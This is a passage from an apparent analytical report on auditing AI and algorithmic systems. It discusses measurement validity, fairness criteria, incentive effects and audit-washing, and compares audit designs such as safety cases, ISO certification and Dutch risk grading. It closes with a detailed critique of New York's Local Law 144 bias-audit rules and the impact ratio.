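| Discriminant | Do the results reflect something else? | Do response times mostly reflect staffing levels? |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts outside the measure? | Do fast clinics catch more of the system's mistakes? |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support existing hypotheses about the construct? | Does measured oversight get worse when nurses are overworked? |
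| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | Do nurses start opening messages and leaving them unread? |

Jacobs and Wallach hold that validity is always a matter of degree and needs critical reasoning to support it. So even when an auditor can give a plain yes or no on a criterion, the case for using that criterion can only be stronger or weaker.

Fairness is harder still, because people disagree about what it is. Suppose the hospital's system sorts 100 messages from older patients, 50 of them truly urgent, and 100 from younger patients, 20 of them truly urgent. In both groups it marks as urgent 80% of the truly urgent messages and 20% of the others, so its error rates are equal. But 40 of the 50 messages it marks urgent from older patients are truly urgent (80%), compared with 16 of 32 from younger patients (50%). The system meets a criterion that requires equal error rates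 but fails one that requires an urgent mark to be equally likely to be correct for both groups.

A dispute of this form arose over COMPAS, a tool used in the American justice system to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and its maker replied that a high score meant the same risk for both groups. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most. An auditor can determine unambiguously whether a system meets either criterion, but not which one the law should have used.

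These problems are an argument against careless criteria, but a much weaker argument for holistic evaluation. An auditor's overall impression that oversight is effective also measures something unobservable, and its assumptions are usually harder to see. Jacobs and Wallach's framework covers quantitative measures and leaves out agreement between human raters, but they note that such agreement plays a key role in qualitative measurement. Anyone who replaces a formula with a panel of experts must therefore show that the experts agree, in addition to everything in the table. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same questions about language models used as judges.

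Formulas can also be unstable. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But critics could find that fault because the scores were explicit. Jacobs and Wallach want people to state their assumptions and test them, which is easier with a published criterion than with an expert's unrecorded reasons.

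### When effort follows the measure

A weak proxy does more damage once somebody gains by scoring well on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes when this happens. In its economic model, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as a worker, to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

Suppose a nurse spends *r* hours a day reading messages carefully and *s* hours opening new ones quickly. The log records *s*, but there is no record of *r*. Both tasks draw on the same attention, so the burden on the nurse depends only on the total, *T* = *r* + *s*. The nurse is content to work eight hours, and any other total imposes a burden of (*T* − 8)²/2. Let the benefit to patients be *r* × *s*, so neither task helps them without the other.

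On a fixed wage the nurse works eight hours and does not mind how they are divided, so the hospital can ask for four hours of quick opening and four of careful reading. The benefit is 16. Suppose the hospital then offers a bonus of 2 for every logged hour of quick opening. Careful reading earns no bonus, so *r* drops to zero. The nurse works ten hours, the point at which the cost of a little more work, *T* − 8 per hour, equals the bonus. The logged score rises from 4 to 10, and the benefit falls from 16 to 0. Any positive bonus would make the nurse stop reading carefully, so the hospital does best to pay none, even though it can measure speed perfectly.

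Unlike with a bonus, the hospital usually gains nothing by exceeding an audit criterion. If the nurse still works eight hours and follows instructions once the criterion is met, the damage depends on how demanding the criterion is.

| Arrangement | Careful reading (hours) | Quick opening (hours) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, no criterion | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Criterion: at least 5 logged hours | 3 | 5 | 15 |
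| Criterion: at least 7 logged hours | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Bonus of 2 per logged hour | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The total collapse in the last row happens only if the two tasks compete fully for the same effort, nobody can measure careful reading, and patients gain nothing without it. The nurse must also be willing to do some careful reading without extra pay, or removing the bonus would not bring it back. Finally, the same person must do both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. For example, a clerk could open and forward the messages, and a bonus for the clerk's speed would not distract the nurse from reading them.

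When the tasks compete less strongly, some reward for the measured one may be worthwhile. If the agent is indifferent to risk, or the measure is exact, the model gives this rule:

best bonus = value of an hour of speed − (value of an hour of care × hours of care lost per extra hour of speed)

Suppose an extra hour spent on speed is worth 3 and an extra hour spent on care is worth 5. If each extra hour on speed displaces 0.4 hours of care, the best bonus for speed is 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best bonus is 3 − 4 = −1, so the hospital should discourage speed. The tasks can also help each other, since a nurse who opens messages as they arrive avoids a backlog and may read each one more carefully. If an extra hour on speed adds 0.2 hours of care, the best bonus rises to 3 + 1 = 4, which is more than speed is worth by itself.

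Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence concerns contracts and pay, not audits. Home-remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by saying that commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. If that explanation is right, rewarding one task is safer when the task that might be neglected is measured better.

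An assessor who can tell careful reading from careless reading, even roughly, supplies some of that missing measurement, which is a strong reason to include judgement in an audit. But a hospital can also work towards an assessor's good opinion, and if a polished presentation improves that opinion, staff will spend time on the presentation.

### Organisations built to be audited

The nurse in this model moves effort between existing tasks. Michael Power, the accounting scholar who described the "regress of mistrust", makes the broader claim that organisations change their structure so that auditors can examine them. A London School of Economics (LSE) summary of his book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes a shift from direct government control towards regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Organisations introduced quantitative performance measures to become "auditable", and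 a culture of measured performance developed alongside them. Managers at the hospital might replace the nurses' conversations about worrying messages with a form that records each decision, because an auditor can inspect a form, even though the conversations may have caught more mistakes.

Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that these effects persist because of the audit trail. People who follow the trail produce accounts that an auditor can check, and following it also makes them inclined to keep producing such accounts.

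AstraZeneca changed as it prepared for its audit. Managers talked to their teams about the ethical principles, and business areas built mechanisms to show that they followed them. Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparation was taking. The auditors used open questions, so Power's argument seems to apply to auditing in general, and would still apply to a hospital that replaced fixed criteria with a holistic evaluation.

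It is unclear how often the reshaping does harm. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticisms that the original thesis centred on Britain, lacked an underlying mechanism, and tended to draw on cases where the effect had already appeared. Such cases can show that auditing sometimes reshapes organisations, but not how often. In Power's later model, auditing can also add value. A hospital that starts keeping a log for its auditor may discover delays that nobody had noticed.

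### Audit-washing

Even a correct finding can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. Critics call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an inadequate audit can falsely assure people that a company complies with laws or norms and, at worst, excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce.

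One of its examples is Google's privacy assessments. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google's assessments suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against its services several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. An assessor could have judged every goal correctly and still misled readers about the company's compliance.

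A pass is less reassuring the more often harmful systems pass. Suppose 30 of every 100 sorting systems are harmful, and a narrow audit passes 95% of the harmless ones and 85% of the harmful ones. About 28% of the systems that pass are still harmful, so a certificate should lower a patient's estimate of the risk by only about two percentage points. A careful reader can see how little the auditor tested from a report that lists each criterion, but most patients will see only the certificate.

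Broader audits can fail in a different way. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit, and in 2020 the auditors published a report that sharply criticised the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. A German Marshall Fund paper credits the auditors with the necessary independence, but they worked to no predetermined standard, looked only at the United States and could not make the company act. Facebook's chief operating officer said that it would not make every change they called for. The paper concludes that audit-washing remains a risk without broader standards and a method for comparing audits. That argument also counts against audits that rely on judgement alone.

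Standards can also be too tightly specified, as Lam and colleagues concede in their warning about checklists. If a checklist rule had required Facebook to remove a specified kind of post within a day, a regulator could have proved a breach from the records. The auditors instead concluded that Facebook's approach to civil rights was "too reactive and piecemeal". Readers learned more about the company from that conclusion, but it gave a regulator nothing definite to enforce.

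## Ways to combine fixed criteria with structured judgement

An auditor can apply fixed criteria to some parts of an audit and use judgement in others. Four existing designs do this, each leaving a different part to judgement. One requirement, "the developer shall manage bias risk", is enough to compare them.

Suppose the requirement applies to the company that built the hospital's message-sorting system, and every auditor receives the same file. In the developer's tests, the system wrongly marked 4% of urgent messages as routine when patients wrote in their first language and 9% when they wrote in a second language. The developer accepted this gap because the hospital's nurses reread all messages marked routine by the end of the day. Nobody has measured how many of the missed messages the nurses catch.

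### Criteria that require a justification

The drafter of justification criteria first lists the decisions that a developer must make but no rule can sensibly settle in advance, such as which patient groups to compare and how large a gap between them to accept. The drafter then writes a criterion for each decision that requires the developer to record what it chose and why. The auditor confirms that the record exists and is truthful, then judges whether the reasons are good enough. Lam and colleagues use this design in several of their New York sub-criteria and compare such decisions to the "choice moments" of qualitative research, where a researcher's discretion shapes the result.

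For the sorting system, one criterion might read "evidence shall show why the developer accepted any remaining gap between groups". Every auditor would then answer the same question, but they would have to judge whether the developer's reason is adequate instead of what "manage" means. One auditor might accept the nurses' rereading as a sensible second check, while another might reject it because nobody has tested it. Their disagreement would be about one sentence in the file, which a third person could read and judge.

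For social questions, Lam and colleagues want auditors who have expertise in fields such as ethics or sociology and who consult others when they are unsure. They also report that auditors learn to make these judgements mostly on the job, and that the field rarely discusses how to handle unclear cases.

The design becomes much weaker if the auditor only checks that a reason exists, as ForHumanity's "should" criteria come close to allowing. "Nurses reread the messages" and "a fix would cost too much" would then both pass. A drafter can prevent this by specifying what a justification must contain, such as evidence for every factual claim. Under that rule the developer fails, and both auditors would probably agree, because the file contains no evidence that nurses reread the messages.

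Auditors can also use what they learn under one criterion when they assess another. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. They want the auditor who learns this from the company's risk assessment to tell the colleague checking the bias statistics, who can then ask whether the chosen metric takes page position into account. Supporters of holistic evaluation fear that a list of criteria will miss such connections, and making this one depends on somebody noticing the problem and mentioning it.

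The minimum public report that Lam and colleagues propose leaves out the company's justification and the auditor's reasons for accepting it. A reader who learns only that the criterion on remaining gaps was "met" cannot tell whether the auditor was the trusting one or the sceptical one.

### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is about how organisations manage AI. It uses the term "AI management system" for the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it provides, develops or uses. The system covers several areas, including risk, data quality, security, ethics and the checking of algorithms. A certification body audits it and issues a certificate if the system conforms to the standard.

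In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that sets rules for the certifiers (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers auditor competence, conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take, and includes a certificate template. Its stated aims include consistency between certifiers.

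The certifier records each failure to meet a requirement as a "nonconformity" and grades it major or minor. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity*, a published exchange among the bodies that supervise certifiers, reproduces the definitions. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can together count as major if they indicate a systemic failure, though the definition does not specify how many. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the organisation's plan to correct it, and checks at a later visit whether the organisation carried out the plan.

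The 2018 exchange concerns a company seeking certification under ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Its management review did not demonstrably cover two topics that the standard requires. The certifier graded this failure as minor because the quality department was handling both topics anyway. The company added them to its review template and promised to use the new template the following year, and the certifier issued the certificate. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, objected. It accepted that the certifier had followed the definitions exactly, but pointed out that the audit had shown that the company did not meet every requirement. RvA argued that the same failure would have been major under the previous edition of the rules.

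The reply defended the two grades on the grounds that the right grade depends on the nature and context of the failure, and that intended results can differ even between organisations of similar size in the same business. This is reasonable for a standard that has to suit very different organisations, but it means the same lapse can block a certificate at one company and not at another. Certifiers have also written their own definitions. In another case, European Accreditation found that one certifier had defined a major nonconformity as a finding with "crucial impact" on the system's objectives, which did not match the standard.

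If the developer had set an objective that the system should miss no more than 5% of urgent messages from any group, the 9% figure would show that the objective was not being met. An auditor who found no response to that figure would have good grounds for a major nonconformity. If the objective was only to monitor differences between groups and discuss them every year, the management system could conform fully with the same 9% figure. The ambiguity in "manage" therefore remains, first in the objectives the developer writes for itself and then in the distinction between major and minor nonconformities.

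An auditor can still challenge an objective that is too weak to serve the developer's own policy. But a patient or hospital can learn from the certificate only that the developer has a working system for managing AI, not about the gap between 4% and 9%. Product certification is a separate step, though a management system certificate can contribute to it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long had to prepare them. When the claim concerns something else, such as fairness, engineers usually call the document an assurance case, but it works the same way. Lam and colleagues say their procedure for verifying evidence builds on proposals to adapt such claim-based methods to AI.

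The developer begins with a top claim and the conditions under which it is meant to hold. Here, the top claim might be that patients at this hospital who write in a second language face no materially greater risk of a missed urgent message than other patients. The developer then divides this into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. The developer must also explain why the evidence supports the claims and state any assumptions. A reviewer checks the structure for weak evidence, steps that do not follow and dangers missing from the argument.

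The argument about the sorting system needs at least two smaller claims. The first, which the test results support, is that the system misses 4% of urgent messages in one group and 9% in the other, or 40 and 90 out of every 1,000. The second is that the nurses' rereading removes most of the difference.

| Share of missed messages that nurses catch | Still missed, first language | Still missed, second language |
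|---|---|---|
| 90% in both groups | 4 | 9 |
| 50% in both groups | 20 | 45 |
| 90% in first language, 50% in second | 4 | 45 |

The last row is the worrying one because a message whose unusual phrasing makes it hard for the software may also be hard for a tired nurse. The developer originally argued that nurses reread everything, with the unstated assumption that they reread both kinds of message equally well. Stating that assumption as a claim that needs evidence makes it much easier to challenge, and a reviewer should conclude that the developer has not yet supported the top claim.

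This design mostly fixes the form of the argument. The reviewer still has to judge how much extra risk is "material", whether the evidence is strong enough and whether the argument is complete. The ambiguity in "manage bias risk" therefore ends up partly in the wording of the top claim and partly in the links below it. The open-ended top claim also lets a reviewer raise problems that a list of criteria would leave out. For example, a reviewer who suspects that the system treats elderly patients' messages as less urgent can object that the case is too narrow, even though nobody wrote a criterion about age.

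Because the developer writes the safety case, it will tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion it wants. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for thirty years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. A sceptical reader could have found faults in the document, but the safety case format did not itself provide for one.

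The rules determine how much the public learns. If the developer publishes the whole case, readers get more information than under any of the other designs. If a regulator reads the case privately and announces only that it is satisfied, the public learns the verdict but not the reasons for it.

### Graded risk scores

An auditor can also score how well an organisation controls each risk on a fixed list. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits Dutch ministries, did this in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It used a framework from its *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court had developed the framework in consultation with government organisations because the government had no such set of basic requirements.

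The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) (the Court's name in Dutch), lists 63 questions on governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls. Ethics has no questions of its own, and the framework instead links ethical principles such as fairness to questions under the other headings. The auditors worked in three steps:

1. They rated each control, meaning each measure an organisation takes against a risk, as effective, partly effective or not effective, using documents and interviews.
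2. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. If a control was not effective, the remaining risk was high by default, but they could lower it because of the context or other safeguards.
3. They decided whether the organisation's use of the algorithm met the framework as a whole.

At least two people made each assessment before the whole team discussed it and checked it for consistency. Before the auditors finalised the ratings, the audited organisations could comment on them and supply more documents.

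Three of the nine algorithms met the framework's requirements. They linked traffic fines to addresses, helped to assess drivers' medical fitness, and sent municipalities alerts about welfare payments. Of the six that failed, three were used for pensions, housing benefit and pandemic support for businesses, and they failed mainly on IT controls, such as limits on who could access or change the algorithm. The other three, which belonged to the police, the migration directorate and the office that checks passport photographs, failed on several counts. The Court chose algorithms that it thought likely to be used badly, so the results are weak evidence about government algorithms in general.

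Two of the 63 questions are directly about bias: whether the organisation ensures that its choices about the model create no bias, and whether the data are free of undesirable bias. The auditors found that most of the organisations did not check for bias, and said they could not rule it out in some of the algorithms. The passport office could not see which variables its supplier's software used. A financial auditor who lacks evidence may have to disclaim an opinion. The Dutch method instead counts a missing control as a high risk unless something else compensates for it, which gives organisations a reason to produce the evidence.

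Given the developer's file, an assessor might call the control partly effective, because the developer tested for bias but not for the effect of the rereading. The method states a default only for controls that are not effective, so the assessor has to choose a level of remaining risk. The rereading is also the kind of context that can lower that level, so the ambiguity is now in how much to lower it.

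It also affects the pass mark. According to the report's text, an algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on one or more of the important elements. But the published chart, which covers twelve such elements, combines two of the auditors' three grades into a single "medium to high" category. Readers therefore cannot tell from the chart which risks the auditors rated medium, or whether a medium risk on bias would have been enough to fail.

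Auditors of large European platforms may grade a positive opinion by adding comments to it. The assurance levels proposed for frontier AI developers concern the audit more than the size of a risk.

### Where the judgement goes

The same file could produce quite different reports.

| Design | Likely report on the developer | What two auditors could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Justification criteria | Met or not met | Whether untested rereading is an adequate reason |
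| Management-system certification | Certificate, if the developer followed a sound process of its own | Whether a lapse is major or minor |
| Safety case | Top claim not yet supported | How large a gap is material, and what the argument omits |
| Graded risk scores | Medium or high remaining risk | How far rereading lowers the risk |

In all of these designs, the answer depends on judgement as well as evidence. The designs arguably move that judgement from the verdict to whether a reason, an objective, an argument or a safeguard is adequate. People who want unambiguous opinions could object that an auditor can hide leniency in any of these judgements and then report a definite result that looks more solid than it is.

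The move is still useful, as the responses to the Dutch audit show. The Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), a letter from the Dutch interior ministry, includes replies from the audited organisations. The police objected that the Court was wrong to present their system alongside algorithms that make decisions about individuals, because it predicts crime in neighbourhoods and makes no such decisions. They also said that the Court had applied general data protection law when a separate law on police data governs the system. The Social Insurance Bank, which runs the pension algorithm, argued that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning systems and that its own simple, rule-based algorithm had equivalent controls in another form.

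The Court answered that it had based the framework on existing laws and standards, and called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying. An outsider can follow this argument and separate its two questions. The first is which law applies to police data, which a lawyer can answer. The second is whether a system that directs patrols to neighbourhoods needs a bias check even if it never names a suspect. That is a question of values, and the Court seems to have the better case, since past police attention to a district can distort the data that the system learns from. The two questions would have been hard to separate if the Court had published only an overall impression that the police used their algorithm irresponsibly.

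Openness to challenge also helped the Court correct a mistake. Its draft report said that the passport office had no public privacy policy, and the Court removed the passage after the office showed that it had one.

But a dispute may remain unresolved even when everyone can inspect it. The state secretary responsible for digital affairs promised to address the shortcomings, and asked ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use meanwhile. Based on their answers, all six stayed in use. The police maintained that their system's low risk made a privacy impact assessment unnecessary, although such an assessment is partly meant to determine how high the risk is.

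Who assigns the grade also matters, because a flexible scale encourages leniency when the people who apply it benefit from a low score. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and the Court concluded that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

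The published Dutch verdicts also do not show that structured judgement is reliable. The auditors settled their ratings together, which probably removed some errors but does not show that two teams working separately would reach the same rating. Similarly, common rules on competence make agreement more likely among certifiers trained under ISO/IEC 42006, but do not demonstrate it.

Supporters of holistic evaluation still worry about harms that nobody listed. A safety case gives reviewers the most room to raise such harms, because they can challenge its top-level claim on any grounds. The Dutch questions give them less room, although some are broad, and a justification criterion covers only the decisions its drafter thought of. These designs therefore narrow the dispute without settling it. Their main advantage over an unexplained verdict is that they produce reasons, but most of that advantage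 is lost if the auditor does not disclose them.

Auditors' published reasons can also reduce the judgement needed later. If several auditors reject "nurses reread the messages" as a safeguard because nobody measured its effect, the drafter can add a criterion requiring developers to measure the effect of any safeguard they rely on. The next auditor can verify that directly, and has more time to judge whether the remaining gap is acceptable.

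## New York's bias-audit law turned into audit criteria

A drafter has to make many choices before an auditor can check a requirement as vague as "effective human oversight". New York City's law on hiring software should be easier to turn into audit criteria, because it requires auditors to look for differences between groups of applicants. Anyone with the right records can calculate these differences, and the city's rules include the formulas.

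### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, which are roughly programs whose scores or recommendations substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may not screen candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the nation.

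The statute defines the audit only as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact, meaning that the tool's results favour some groups over others, whether or not anyone intended it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its rules. If a tool advances or classifies candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor instead calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. The auditor calculates these ratios for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The published summary gives the size, rate and ratio of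 every group, and the number of people whose sex or race was not recorded.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, because one person's result can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In one of the department's worked examples, a résumé-screening tool assesses 2,571 people, including 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom 7 advance. Their impact ratio is 0.79. If one more had advanced, it would have been 0.90. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

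Auditors must normally use historical data, which come from real use of the tool by one or more employers. If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", they may use other data, called test data. The department has set no standard for that phrase, which is odd because significance is a property of a difference between groups. A tool that treated everyone alike would show no significant difference however many applicants it assessed. A better criterion would be how large a difference must be for the data to reveal it. For example, an auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 50% and 40%.

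Local Law 144 sets no impact ratio below which a tool fails its audit. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer keep using that tool. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. As Lam and colleagues point out, an employer can comply without its tool passing the audit.

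The law therefore gives a regulator clear criteria for checking the employer: whether there was an audit, whether it was recent, and whether the summary is on the website. It doesn't include criteria for judging the tool, so an auditor who wants to give an opinion on whether the tool passes has to find them somewhere else.

### The impact ratio at work

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

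The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, from 1978, treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.8 is exactly at that threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced. New York did not adopt the four-fifths rule, but employers can expect readers to apply it. Auditors from the firm BNH.AI, writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, call Local Law 144 a disclosure law with no standard for acceptable results, and warn that ratios below four-fifths may attract scrutiny.

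Two auditors with the same counts will calculate the same ratio, but they may count applicants differently. The BNH.AI auditors describe tools that sort applicants into more than two categories without giving a score. Suppose a tool puts 20 men and 10 women in band A, 40 men and 50 women in band B, and 40 of each in band C. If only band A counts as success, the women's ratio is 0.5. If A and B both count, it is 1.0. The auditors say the right approach may depend on how the employer uses the bands. They also ask whether someone who applied for dozens of positions should count once or dozens of times.

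### Two exact tests that disagree

A ratio measures how large a gap is, but not how easily chance could have produced it. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would turn up if the tool treated both groups alike. By convention, the gap is significant if that probability is less than 5%.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Below four-fifths? | Probability of such a gap by chance | Significant? |
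|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 410 of 1,000 | 0.82 | No | About 0.005% | Yes |
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Yes | About 52% | No |

At the large employer, 45.5% of all applicants advance. If the tool were neutral, the gap between two groups of 1,000 would typically be around 2.2 percentage points. The actual gap is 9 points, about four times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. At the small employer, a neutral tool would produce a gap of three people about half the time.

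Both tests are observable in the strictest sense, since an auditor can rerun them and get exactly the same result. Yet their results conflict for each employer, so someone still has to decide how to combine them. Both employers' tools fail if failing one test is enough, and neither fails if a tool has to fail both. An auditor who uses only the significance test will miss severe bias at small employers, while one who uses only the four-fifths rule will overlook a gap that deprived 90 women of an interview at the large employer. A drafter who chooses between the tests has to decide which mistake is worse, and more precise formulas can't settle that.

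### The trouble with the median

A more basic weakness of the rule for tools that give scores is that it only compares how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, but the 20 highest scorers are all men. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the women's impact ratio is 1.0 and the published audit will show no difference between the sexes. An employer who interviews the top 20 will still interview no women.

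Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, explain the problem in general terms. Using the median amounts to assuming that half of all applicants succeed, and few employers interview half of their applicants. A scoring tool gives two groups equal outcomes only if, for every possible cut-off *z*,

P(score ≥ *z* | group A) = P(score ≥ *z* | group B).

The median rule checks this at only one value of *z*. In one of their examples, both groups have bell-shaped score distributions with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 5 for group A and 15 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1.0. An employer who set the cut-off at 60 would advance about 2% of group A and 25% of group B. A cut-off of 40 would instead put group B at a disadvantage, with 75% advancing against 98% of group A. The department's first draft of the rules compared the groups'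 average scores, which would also have missed the problem because the averages are equal.

Filippi and colleagues, who work at the company Holistic AI, propose two replacements. Both use the impact ratio at every cut-off, from advancing everyone to advancing no one. The first is the average of those ratios, and the second is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. If men and women in the earlier example of 200 applicants are evenly mixed in the rest of the top half and throughout the bottom half, the women's average ratio is about 0.76, and their ratio reaches 0.8 at only about 65% of cut-offs. Both results are below the threshold of 0.8 that Filippi and colleagues suggest, so both measures would flag the tool.

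They also tested the median rule on data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and advanced those who scored at least 50 out of 100. Each model was checked once for sex and once for ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the company's real cut-off disagreed about whether some group fell below four-fifths, and in three of those four the real cut-off showed a disparity that the median missed. The data come from only one company, and the two methods agreed in the other 16 comparisons. But the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median rule should do well. The rule would probably do worse for an employer who advances one applicant in ten.

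An average over all cut-offs gives weight to cut-offs that no employer would use. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the simplest remedy is to calculate the ratio at that cut-off. If a vendor sells the same tool to many employers with different cut-offs, someone has to decide which ones matter. The city kept the median, which avoids that decision and lets auditors agree on a number, but that number may have little to do with who gets an interview.

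### Fourteen criteria

Lam and colleagues turned the law into fourteen criteria, in three groups. The company does the testing and the auditor checks it.

| Group | What the criteria ask for | Does the law demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (eight criteria, Q.A to Q.H) | Definitions of the tool, the dataset, the demographic categories, a favourable outcome and the rate; identification of the favoured and disfavoured groups; impact ratios; significance tests | Mostly, but the law requires no significance test |
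| Governance (three criteria, G.A to G.C) | Someone is accountable for the risk of disparate impact, has clearly defined duties and has carried them out | No |
| Risk assessment (three criteria, R.A to R.C) | The company has completed a risk assessment that identifies the risks of bias and evaluates them appropriately | No |

Lam and colleagues defend the last two groups as the minimum context for trusting the ratios. The statute allows them, since it says that an audit shall include "but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact. Still, an employer whose tool failed all six extra criteria would not have violated Local Law 144, provided that it published the required figures. A tool could also pass this set of criteria without complying with the law.

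Even this longer set has no minimum ratio. When a group's ratio is below 0.8, sub-criterion Q.G.1 requires the company to justify why the group is at a disadvantage. BABL AI's published audit reports define a justification as a compelling reason with "normative force, as opposed to solely explanatory power". Under that definition, a company could not pass by saying that fewer women had the degree its tool looks for. It would have to show that the job needs the degree. This is a demanding standard if the auditor enforces it, and the auditor has to judge whether a reason is compelling enough.

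### Which parts an auditor can observe

Each criterion has at least one sub-criterion that spells out the evidence. Some of them leave the auditor almost nothing to decide.

| Sub-criterion | What the auditor has to establish | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Q.E.1 | The company calculated a group's selection rate as favourable outcomes divided by all outcomes | Observable |
| Q.H.1 | The company used one named significance test for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller ones | Observable |
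| R.A.1 | The company finished its risk assessment less than a year before the audit report came out | Verifiable from dated records |
| Q.D.1 | The company's definition of a favourable outcome is "appropriate" | Judgement |
| R.C.2 | The company assessed its risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner" | Judgement |

How an auditor applies Q.D.1 can determine the result. In an example from Lam and colleagues, an auditor has to judge whether interview rates or hiring rates are the better basis. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women get interviews after the tool has ranked them, and the employer then hires 10 of the men and 5 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9 for interviews and 0.5 for hiring. One auditor could choose the interview ratio, arguing that the tool only affects interviews, while another could choose the hiring ratio because managers saw the tool's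 ranking when they made their offers. Both auditors would fully satisfy Q.E.1.

Q.H.1 requires the two-sample Z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, for the rest. But it does not specify whether "sample" means each group or both together. Suppose 15 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women advance. An auditor who counts each group separately has samples of 20 and uses Fisher's test, which gives a p-value of 5.4%, just short of significance. An auditor who counts both groups together has a sample of 40 and uses the Z-test, which gives 2.5%, a significant gap. A few more words would fix this ambiguity, which is an advantage of precise criteria over vague ones like "sufficiently rigorous".

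By a simple count, 15 of the 38 sub-criteria depend on terms such as "justification", "appropriate", "properly" or "sufficiently". Twelve of these are in the statistical group and none are in the governance group.

All fourteen criteria probably meet Lam and colleagues' definition of "unambiguous" if it requires only that the auditor be certain, but the 15 sub-criteria that call for judgement do not meet it if a second auditor would have to agree. Deleting those sub-criteria would have met the stricter standard but made the audit worse. Q.E.2, for instance, requires the median rule for tools that give scores, and every auditor could confirm that a company had followed it, even for the tool whose top 20 are all men. Q.D.2 makes companies justify their cut-offs only if they use selection rates, so a company that reports scoring rates does not have to. The auditor's best chance of catching the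 problem is in the risk assessment, which the law does not require and for which the criteria are most loosely worded.

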